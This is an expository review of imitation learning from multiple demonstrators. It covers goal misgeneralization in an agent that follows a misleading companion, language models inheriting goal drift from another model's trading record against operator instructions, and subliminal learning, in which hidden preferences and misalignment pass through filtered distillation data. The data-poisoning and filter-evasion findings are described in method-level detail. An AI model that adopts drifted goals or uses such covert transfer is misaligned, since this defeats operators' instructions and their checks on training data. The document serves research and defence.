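MA-BC has no guarantee in this setting, and the experiment's setup favored it. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues calculated L from the experts' true control rules, which a learner with only recordings wouldn't have. They also made each expert's penalty on position and motion a 75/25 blend of the same two extremes, so the experts' priorities already overlapped.

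### Whose priorities the copies serve

The guarantees assume that every expert is Pareto-optimal, but MA-BC receives no reward data, so this assumption can't be checked from its data. The proof shows that each copy earns nearly as much as its expert on every objective. It uses the experts' optimality only at the end, to conclude that a copy close to its expert is also close to the Pareto front. If an expert drives badly, the copy will still match it closely and will also drive badly.

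A reckless driver may also spoil the copies of other drivers. Suppose he is the only one recorded on an icy back road. No other driver's data conflicts with his there, so MA-BC adds his driving to the common data, and the careful driver's copy will drive recklessly on that road too. More recordings fix this only if the careful driver eventually goes there.

Even when the experts are perfect, a Pareto-optimal copy can be a poor choice for the learner. In the courier firm's problem, MA-BC returns one policy that carries only letters and another that carries only parcels. Both are Pareto-optimal, but if the learner values letters and parcels equally, either policy earns a total of 10 when γ = 0.9, whereas the mixed load would earn 16.7. Someone still has to choose between the copies, and if no expert shared the learner's priorities, there may be no good choice.

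Inferring what the experts valued could give the learner more options. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (2025) estimates a separate list of rewards for each expert and reconciles the lists by "reward consensus". If such a method correctly recovered separate rewards for letters and parcels, a planner could weight them equally and find the mixed load, which no expert had demonstrated.

Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, object to matching demonstrators only on average. They pair individual runs by the imitator with individual demonstrations and compare their rewards under a range of possible reward functions. This helps a learner preserve distinct ways of acting but doesn't determine which one it should use.

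### Sorting recordings that have no names

The main version of MA-BC also requires labels showing which expert made each recording. A vehicle learning from traffic usually won't have these labels. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give a second version intended to recover them.

The algorithm scans the mixed data for states with more than one recorded action. It then draws a graph with one node for each action in each of those states, and joins two nodes if their actions occur in the same trip. Each connected group of nodes should belong to one expert.

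On the street, "right at position 3" and "right at position 4" occur in the same trips, so the graph joins them. No trip contains both "right at position 3" and "left at position 4". The graph therefore splits into a left group and a right group, and the algorithm trains a policy on each.

This works only if the recordings contain enough links. If *p* is the smallest chance that one independent observation supplies a needed link, the probability that the graph stays incomplete after N observations is at most

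(K − 1)(1 − p)ᴺ

For the 19 disputed positions and p = 1%, this limit is about 12% after 500 observations and less than 0.1% after 1,000.

However, a single trip can merge the graph's two groups, and more data makes such a trip more likely. If one driver heads right, changes his mind and turns round, his trip links "right" nodes to "left" nodes. The learner is then back to cloning pooled data and wandering along the street. The guarantee rules this out by assuming that each expert always acts the same way in the same state. With three or more experts, it also assumes that no two of them ever choose the same action in a disputed state. Two drivers who turn left at a junction on their way to different depots would break that second assumption. Without the second assumption, the sorting is NP-hard, and no efficient general algorithm is known.

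People do change their minds, and Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, build this into their model. They add a hidden intent *x* to the policy, which becomes π(a | s, x), and a second rule that gives the probability of switching from one intent to another. Their algorithm starts with a guess at both rules and repeats these steps:

1. Work out the most likely sequence of intents behind each recording, given the current rules.
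2. Run the current model to produce some behaviour of its own.
3. Update the policy and the switching rule so that the model's behaviour moves closer to the recordings with their inferred intents.

A poor first guess can be enough to separate the drivers on the street. Suppose the policy for intent 1 initially goes right 60% of the time, the policy for intent 2 goes right 40% of the time, and intents don't change within a trip. A trip of 10 steps to the right is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely under intent 1 as under intent 2. The algorithm therefore assigns the trip to intent 1, and the next update makes that policy go right more reliably. A driver who turns round no longer ruins the split, because the model also allows intents to change mid-trip and can assign the two halves of his trip to different intents.

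Seo and Unhelkar report that IDIL matched or exceeded recent methods at the tasks and was better at inferring intents. It needs a known, finite set of intents and a way to run the learner in its environment during training. They note that different combinations of policy and switching rule can produce the same visible behaviour, so recordings alone may not be enough to determine the experts' intents. Their method can also use intent labels on some recordings, which can reduce this ambiguity.

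Some differences between people are matters of degree. Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, give the example of a four-legged robot that learns from demonstrations at 1 and 3 metres per second but has to run at 2 or 4. Their method, Guided Strategy Discovery, learns a continuous hidden factor that the user can vary afterwards.

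Earlier methods rewarded the learner for any behaviour that revealed its hidden factor, including wandering away from the goal. Guided Strategy Discovery also learns to score how relevant each state and action is to the task, based on where the demonstrators went, and lets the hidden factor vary mainly in the relevant regions. Across three simulated domains, it reproduced unseen values of the factor with about 21% less error than four earlier methods.

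This could give a learner a compromise between a fast driver and a careful one, which MA-BC can't do. But Sreeramdass and colleagues assume that all demonstrators perform the same task optimally and differ only in how they do it. If the drivers had different destinations, the method might learn the destination as another factor to vary, and someone would still have to set it.

### Choosing demonstrators by their effect on the group

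A learner can work out whom to copy from a modest amount of feedback. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of groups, each with a single group score, such as the number of traffic incidents. It estimates each agent's Exchange Value, the average score of groups that include the agent minus the average score of groups that don't. The learner then clones only the agents whose value exceeds a threshold.

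Suppose four drivers, A, B, C and D, appear in every possible pair, and each pair that includes D has three incidents while the others have none. If each incident counts as −1, pairs with D average −3 and pairs without D average 0, so D's Exchange Value is −3. Pairs with A average −1 and pairs without A average −2, so A's value is +1, as are B's and C's. The learner copies A, B and C, including what they did when D was nearby. Deleting the recordings with incidents would lose those examples of careful drivers dealing with a dangerous one.

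Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of selection with cloning everyone in the dataset. They used the battle game StarCraft, the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, and a simulation in which agents share a limited resource. Higher scores are better.

| Task and demonstrators | Everyone | Best-scoring groups | Agents with high Exchange Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three units against five | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
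| Overcooked, Cramped Room, 25% saboteurs | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring, 25% saboteurs | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room, human players | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring, human players | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |
| Shared resource, amount left at the end | 2,694 | 5,324 | 10,577 |

Selecting individual agents scored highest except in Coordination Ring with saboteurs, where selecting groups scored slightly higher. Scores varied enough between runs that it is uncertain which method is better there.

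The human recordings were anonymous, and each player had a new identity in every game. Franzmeyer and colleagues grouped players who behaved similarly and estimated one value per group. They tried many groupings and kept the one with the largest differences in value between groups. The improvement on human data is encouraging for learning from anonymous people, although someone still had to score the games.

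The score represents the learner's own objective in the method, so changing the score can change which demonstrators are selected. In the shared-resource task, Franzmeyer and colleagues ranked the same agents by the amount of the resource left, by total consumption and by how much the worst-off agent consumed. A user who cares about conservation can therefore copy different agents than a user who wants everyone to get something.

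Sheebaelhamd and colleagues criticise the method for keeping or discarding everything an agent did. On the street, a score for reaching the right-hand end would select the driver who goes there, but it would also discard any useful habits of the other driver. A score that counted both ends equally would give the two drivers the same value, and a threshold low enough to keep both would bring back the random walk.

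## An agent that keeps following a misleading companion

A learner that receives its own reward could choose whom to copy, without anyone scoring the demonstrators, by abandoning those who made it lose points. An agent trained at Google DeepMind had the information to do this but didn't. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) taught the agent to pick up a route by watching another player, an ability they call cultural transmission.

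### Spheres in an unknown order

The agent moves through a simulated landscape with bumps, obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to enter the spheres in a cyclic order, in either direction. The computer draws this order at random at the start of each episode and doesn't reveal it. The agent earns one point for the first sphere it enters and for each later one that comes next in the order. If it enters a wrong sphere, it loses a point and carries on as if that sphere were its first.

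With *n* spheres, a randomly chosen order is correct with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, an agent that follows it twice earns 10 points. An agent that follows A, C, E, B, D twice earns a point for its first visit and loses one for each of the other nine, for a total of −8.

During training, the agent could usually see an expert companion, a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The companion disappeared and reappeared at random during an episode, so the agent had to remember the route to keep scoring while it was gone. The agent earned points only for its own visits to spheres, not for staying close to the companion.

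Bhoopchand and colleagues added an auxiliary loss, an extra training target separate from the points. At each step the network had to predict the companion's position relative to its own, and training reduced the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The loss was zero whenever the companion was hidden. It made the network keep track of the companion without rewarding it for following. Agents trained without this loss, without a memory or without a companion all scored zero. The agent trained without a companion learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

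The full agent imitated its companion very faithfully. Every task has two correct directions, and in 1,000 trials, whenever the agent completed a correct round, it went in the direction the companion had shown it.

### The companion that is always wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) paired the trained agent with three companions in worlds with five spheres: the usual expert, one that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always chose an incorrect sphere to visit next. Each pairing ran 100 times, and the companion no longer disappeared.

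With an expert, the agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first try. It followed the anti-expert just as competently, but scored far worse than it would have by acting randomly or doing nothing, which Shah and colleagues say usually scores 0 or 1.

The agent received its own reward as an input, including a −1 at each wrong sphere, but it kept following the anti-expert. Even choosing at random would have been better. After a mistake, two of the other four spheres are correct, one for each direction, so picking one of the four at random gives an average reward of zero for the next visit, while following the anti-expert gives −1.

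Bhoopchand and colleagues report an episode in which the companion showed the agent a wrong route for the first half and then disappeared. The agent kept following that route alone. The team's earlier preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes an episode in which the companion led correctly for 900 steps and then changed to a wrong route. The agent followed it, abandoning an order that had been earning it points. Both results are plots of single episodes, so they don't show how often this happens.

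### Two rules with the same score

During training the companion knew the right order, so two different rules earned the same reward:

- follow the companion, and repeat its route when it disappears
- visit the spheres in the order that earns points

More episodes of the same kind could not have told these rules apart, because they disagree only when the companion is wrong.

The agent's weights were fixed during the test, so repeated penalties could not train it to stop following the anti-expert. During training, a penalty changes the network's weights and makes the behaviour that led to it less likely. In the test, the penalty was only another input, and the agent responded in whatever way had led to reward during training. A −1 in training probably meant that the agent had strayed from the companion's route or misremembered it, and the best response was to copy more closely. When the companion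 is an anti-expert, copying it more closely leads to another penalty.

The way Bhoopchand and colleagues chose the training tasks also favoured following. They measured cultural transmission as

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score and the three A's are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20, 0 and 10, which gives a CT of 0.75. One that also remembers the route perfectly has a CT of 1. An agent that works out the order for itself scores 20 every time, so its CT is 0.

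In a small, empty world with four spheres, the agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the right order by testing different ones without help. In this last, independent stage, its CT fell towards zero while its score kept rising. For the agent in the anti-expert test, the team instead made the worlds harder whenever CT in training rose above a threshold, and easier when it fell too low. The preprint reports that agents trained on such a curriculum no longer reached the independent stage. The curriculum taught the agent to cope with difficult terrain but kept it dependent on its companion.

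The agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, so Bhoopchand and colleagues call the result unsurprising. But it had never met clumsy experts either, and it coped with those. According to the preprint, the agent could work out and remember the right route until random noise made up more than 30% of the companion's movements, and it could still succeed by following at 50%. The agent followed a companion that moved perfectly towards the wrong spheres just as it followed one that stumbled towards the right ones, although only the second was useful.

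### Losing the goal and keeping the skill

Shah and colleagues use this agent as an example of goal misgeneralization. They apply the term when three things are true of a system in a new situation:

1. It still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour does not achieve that goal.
3. Its behaviour does achieve some other goal, one that also fits how it behaved in training.

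Under this definition, a system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the network, so the agent doesn't have to represent a goal or want anything.

An agent that loses competence fails differently. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, scoring about zero. The agent following the anti-expert crosses difficult terrain efficiently and collects a penalty at each stop, so its skill makes the outcome worse.

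Whether the agent meets the first condition is debatable. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it could not solve the task without a companion, so it may follow an anti-expert partly because it can't find the right order by itself. That would be a gap in its abilities as well as a wrong goal. The episode in which the companion switched from a right route to a wrong one is better evidence that the agent meets the condition. By then the agent had seen the correct order, and in other episodes it repeated such an order from memory after the companion left, but here it kept following the companion.

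The same thing can happen to a learner that infers a reward from someone's choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights by watching Alice, who dislikes stops, night flights and high prices. Her true reward is −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant infers +1, −5 and +2. The table gives both scores for one of the choices it learned from.

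| Flight | Alice's reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both rewards rank Alice's choice highest, so this example can't show that the assistant is wrong. But if there are several non-stop flights, the assistant will book an expensive one that flies at night.

### What might make the agent stop following

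Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with a variety of companions, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from its own, which should teach it when to copy and when to explore for itself. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion, but neither paper reports testing whether such training stops the agent from following anti-experts.

A rough calculation suggests that the benefit of checking a companion's reliability would depend on how many companions mislead. Suppose a share *q* of them are anti-experts. An agent that always follows scores about (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q points per sphere. An agent that stops following a companion after the first penalty, and then does nothing, scores about 1 − q. If 30% of companions mislead, the agent that checks scores about 0.70 and the one that always follows scores about 0.40, so checking is clearly better. If 1% mislead, the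 scores are about 0.99 and 0.98, and the difference might be too small to affect what the agent learns in training.

Shah and colleagues did test more varied training on two other agents. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the end. When they put the coin in the middle, the agent typically ran past it. Placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level during training was enough to make the agent collect it anywhere.

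The other test used a small grid with apples, which earn points, and monsters, which cost points unless the agent is carrying a shield. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it during training. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

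These are clear successes that took little effort, but in each case the designers already knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues admit that the hard part is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment. This is especially difficult with companions, because an agent trained with companions that are wrong from the start might still trust one that leads correctly at first and goes wrong later.

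They also propose keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a human whenever the models disagree. For example, one model might follow the anti-expert while another leaves it. But requiring unanimity may mean consulting the human so often that the system is of little use.

Another possible safeguard is to make the agent give more weight to its own reward. Giving it the reward as an input was evidently not enough. Reinforcement learning did teach the agent in the small, empty world to use its rewards to test different orders. But its training companion was also reliable, so this doesn't show how it would treat an anti-expert. A learner that has only unlabelled recordings can't use this safeguard.

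### Language models that take over another agent's work

A language model can also encounter another agent's behaviour after training, when it takes over a half-finished task and the record of the earlier work is in its context (the text it reads before acting). This doesn't change the model's weights, unlike acquiring traits by training on a teacher's outputs. The model also has an advantage over the DeepMind agent, because its instructions state the goal in words.

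Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, told the model to maximise a fund's profits. Messages from stakeholders then pressed it to invest in companies with low emissions instead, and praised it if it gave in. The two aims required different stocks. Menon and colleagues measured departure from the instructions, or goal drift, as

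drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit stocks − money in low-emission stocks) / total budget

The drift score is 0 when the model follows its instructions completely and 1 when it does the opposite. A fund with 75% in profit stocks and 25% in low-emission stocks has a drift score of 0.25.

GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted over 30 steps of pressure, while the newer models' drift stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue for 10 steps with the same instructions. Although Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the direct pressure, they generally made trades that increased the drift.

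Two more experiments changed the goal partway through. In the first, the instructions set the goal as low emissions for the first 32 steps and profit afterwards. GPT-4o-mini handled the first 42 steps, and another model took over for the last 10. In the second, each model continued from its own work. It pursued profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. "Thinking" models reason in writing before they act.

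| Model | Continuing a drifted run | Zero drift after the 32-step switch | Adopting a new goal after its own run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Consistently | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Inconsistent | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopted the drift | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Inconsistent | Not consistently | Usually |
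| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Inconsistent | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Not consistently | No |

The middle column is weaker evidence of an inherited goal than it looks. After the 32-step switch, most models invested new money in profit stocks, as instructed, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the model to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. But the models could equally be described as having inherited a portfolio and only partly changed it. Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini in the first column are more convincing cases, because their own trades moved the fund further from its goal.

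Clearer instructions helped some models. After taking over a drifted run, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly when the prompt left out the requirement about existing holdings, but consistently followed it perfectly when the prompt included that requirement. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and standard Gemini did slightly worse.

A model's general obedience to the system prompt was a poor predictor of whether it would resist being led by an earlier record. Menon and colleagues placed a user instruction to keep emissions low directly after a system instruction to pursue profit, and ran each model 10 times. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was one of the models most easily led by GPT-4o-mini's record. The Gemini models usually followed the user instruction, yet they readily adopted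 a new system goal after their own earlier run.

The effect was much smaller in a simulated emergency room, where models were instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to put the sickest first. Among the models that took over from a GPT-4o-mini run under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable remaining drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio, but say the models' own values or the length of the simulations could also explain the difference.

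The trading results come from 10 runs per experiment and the hospital results from 5. Every model in the first trading test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might have misled different models. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring what an agent reads when it takes over another agent's work, but they did not test whether this prevents drift.

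## A language model that takes on its teacher's preferences

The models that continued GPT-4o-mini's trading could read what it had done. But a language model trained on another model's output can also acquire a preference that is never mentioned in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

Engineers call this kind of training distillation. They normally use it to pass useful behaviour from a capable model, the teacher, to another model, the student. The teacher is the demonstrator here and the student is the learner.

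### Numbers from a model that loves cats

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher receives thousands of requests to continue short lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
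4. The student starts as a copy of the same base model, without the prompt about cats. The researchers train it to predict the remaining replies, which is behavioural cloning applied to text.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count how often it names the cat.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, on 10,000 replies. It named the cat in 9.5% of its answers before training and 39.0% afterwards. They note that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

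Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour from teacher to student, according to Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Hu and colleagues tested a related method, in which the teacher selects data instead of writing it. They took 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers and selected the 25,000 that best fitted a hidden instruction to be misaligned. All five models trained on these pairs gave more misaligned answers to open-ended questions than models trained on random pairs, although four of the five were unrelated to the model that made the selection. Selecting pairs for sycophancy also worked on all five.

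Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers about animals. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, therefore trained control students on numbers from the same base model without the preference. They counted only the increase over these controls, and still found an effect.

It is less clear which feature of the numbers causes the transfer. Tang and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano by shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which destroyed their order and their connection to the requests. But when Tang and colleagues drew numbers independently, matching only how often the teacher began a reply with each one, students based on the much smaller Pythia-160M still acquired 40–92% of the original effect. Students based on OLMo models acquired 5–36%.

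*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens". A token is a piece of text that the model writes as one unit, and divergence tokens occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. The paper also notes that the animal experiments, such as those with a teacher that loves cats, can't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only a tendency to mention the animal.

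### Why numbers can change an answer about animals

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. It is short if the student learns by squared error. Suppose the teacher takes a small training step Δ_T that makes it like cats. This step also changes the teacher's output on other inputs, including requests for numbers. For an input *x*, the change is approximately

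J(x)Δ_T

where J(x) is a matrix of slopes, giving the effect of each weight on each output. The student now takes one small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output on *x*. With step size η, its weights change by

Δ_S = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ_T

The overlap between the two steps is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J(x)Δ_T|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. If that step changed the teacher's numbers at all, the student moves partly in the direction that made the teacher like cats.

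For example, a model might have two weights, *u* and *v*, with a score of *u* + *v* for some number and a score of *u* for cats. The teacher and student both start with the weights at zero. The teacher trains on cats and raises *u* to 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.1. The student trains only to match that number score. Both weights affect the score equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.05. The student's cat score therefore rises half as much as the teacher's did, without any training on cats. In a different model, whose cat score was −*u*, the same training would have lowered the cat score.

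The derivation needs identical starting weights, a change in the teacher small enough for the slopes to stay roughly constant, and a single small gradient step by the student on the teacher's outputs. Real students take hundreds of steps on sampled text. The derivation also gives only the direction of the student's change, not its size, which could be negligible. In many of the experiments, the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt that leaves its weights unchanged, so the argument doesn't directly apply to those experiments.

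Hu and colleagues offer an argument for these prompted teachers. Let s* be the hidden prompt and *s* any other prompt. If the original model tries to predict the teacher's replies using *s*, its average loss is

constant + KL( p(reply | request, s*) ‖ p(reply | request, s) )

The divergence is zero when *s* is the hidden prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With enough data, it is therefore possible to identify the hidden prompt from the numbers it produced. But a student that learns by changing its weights may not find that prompt.

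The connection between cats and particular numbers could be meaningful. For example, a model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful connection, but transfer was 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the view that accidental features of the shared weights carry the trait. It isn't conclusive, because the noise may have added new accidental connections, and then the stronger transfer would be weak evidence about the original ones.

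### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models train the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The matrix B has *r* columns, A has *r* rows, and α sets the size of the addition. The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

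Nief and colleagues varied the rank and measured how often Qwen students named the teacher's animal, in per cent.

| Teacher's animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

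For each animal, the effect was strongest at a middle LoRA rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 wolf student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with Qwen's default prompt, which it had seen in training, but 12.9% of the time with an empty one. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings.

However, they used the same learning rate at every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, and the peak in the middle vanished. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose to 256. After training on 25,800 replies from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

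The results so far agree with Nief and colleagues about full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 replies, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly, as did LoRA at every rank tested. More passes over the same data did not make up for having fewer replies. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 replies had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues reported each method at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, after excluding students that no longer wrote coherently. Their percentages are therefore closer to the maximum effect of training than to the result of a typical run. These results are still enough to answer the claim about LoRA, and others have confirmed the answer by different means. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. Hu and colleagues trained only the vectors that represent each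 token, without LoRA, and produced the effect even in Llama models that had barely shown it before.

Nief and colleagues were wrong about the cause but largely right that the effect is fragile. The same data can have a large effect or none, depending on how the student is trained.

Feng and colleagues' explanation is that restricting a student favours simple changes, and that liking cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number sequences. Penalising the size of the weight changes had a similar effect. With 10,000 replies, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with one it did about as well as a rank-8 student.

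This counts against trying to prevent the effect by keeping the student close to its original state. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a penalty meant to do this, based on the KL divergence between the student's output probabilities and the original model's. The penalty requires an extra pass through the model at every training step. Feng and colleagues found that, in training on preference pairs, strengthening a comparable penalty increased transfer, so a developer would need to test such a penalty on the actual student before relying on it.

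### Changing the base model

If transfer depends on shared weights, a simple safeguard is to choose a student with a different base model from the teacher's. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when they trained Qwen on GPT-4o's output, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer*.

Tang and colleagues looked for smaller effects by comparing small models that differed in known ways. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

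| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row had far more such students than chance would produce, so shared starting weights are not necessary, though they make a very large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came from training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. For sampled numbers, changing the base model is a good but incomplete safeguard, since one student in the "both different" row gained 61 points.

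Preferences pass between different models much more readily when the student learns from more than sampled numbers. In some forms of distillation, the student writes the text and is trained by comparing its probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models this way in 26 of 30 pairs. When they left animal names out of the comparison in a variant of this method, transfer dropped sharply, which suggests that much of the signal came directly from the teacher's probabilities for those words.

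Ordinary prose can also carry a preference to a different model. Draganov and colleagues gave teachers a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion, had them answer everyday questions, and removed the answers that referred to it. They then trained other models on what was left. When asked for a favourite, students trained on answers from Gemma 3 named the teacher's target this often:

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
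|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Matching students trained on clean answers never named either target.

This may not be the same phenomenon. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which language models and people could often identify the hidden preference by reading such answers. The teacher that favoured the United Kingdom began one answer with "Oh, love, how dreadful," though a stricter filter later removed that answer. A student with different weights can learn from phrases like that, because it has also read a great deal of British English. These results therefore don't refute the argument from shared weights. Whichever explanation is right, changing the base model gives little protection to a developer who distils ordinary text.

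### Filtering by content

In the number experiments, the filter removes every word. Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues also asked language models to judge the data and gave it to them as examples to learn from, but neither method revealed the teacher's preference. A stricter check of the numbers seems unlikely to find anything.

Prose contains more for a filter to detect. Draganov and colleagues told a language-model judge the hidden target and how the data had been made, then removed everything it flagged. In a separate test, they had another model paraphrase every answer. The table compares how often, in per cent, two students named the target after each treatment and after a random tenth of the data was removed.

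| Target | GPT-4.1: random | Judge | Paraphrase | GPT-4.1 Mini: random | Judge | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the answers in any of these datasets, which was comparable to its false-alarm rate on clean data. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for most of the judge's results, but paraphrasing substantially lowered the Reagan figure for GPT-4.1 Mini, from 78% to 24%. Paraphrasing also coincided with a rise in the United Kingdom figure for the same student, so a developer couldn't count on it.

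The informed judge did catch every example in two other datasets, which were built to change a model's behaviour less subtly. Content filters remain useful against data that openly show unwanted behaviour.

Another possibility is to remove data by influence instead of content, much as *CUPID* did with robot demonstrations. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that this does not work reliably. Most of the methods it tested correctly identified the tokens with the most influence on the student. But training on the least influential tokens sometimes produced as much subliminal learning as training on a random selection.

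### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues turned their argument about prompts into a detector called SALVE. It leaves the model's weights alone and searches for a system prompt that would explain the data:

1. Put a block of adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and train them until the model predicts the teacher's replies well.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it turns the vectors into words.
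3. Sample many possible sentences, keep the few that best predict the data, and extend them one sentence at a time.

In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal. The average prediction loss was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the true prompt, so SALVE's prompts achieved about three-quarters of the reduction in loss that the true prompt did. Seven standard prompt-search methods, each run 20 times, never produced a prompt that named the right animal.

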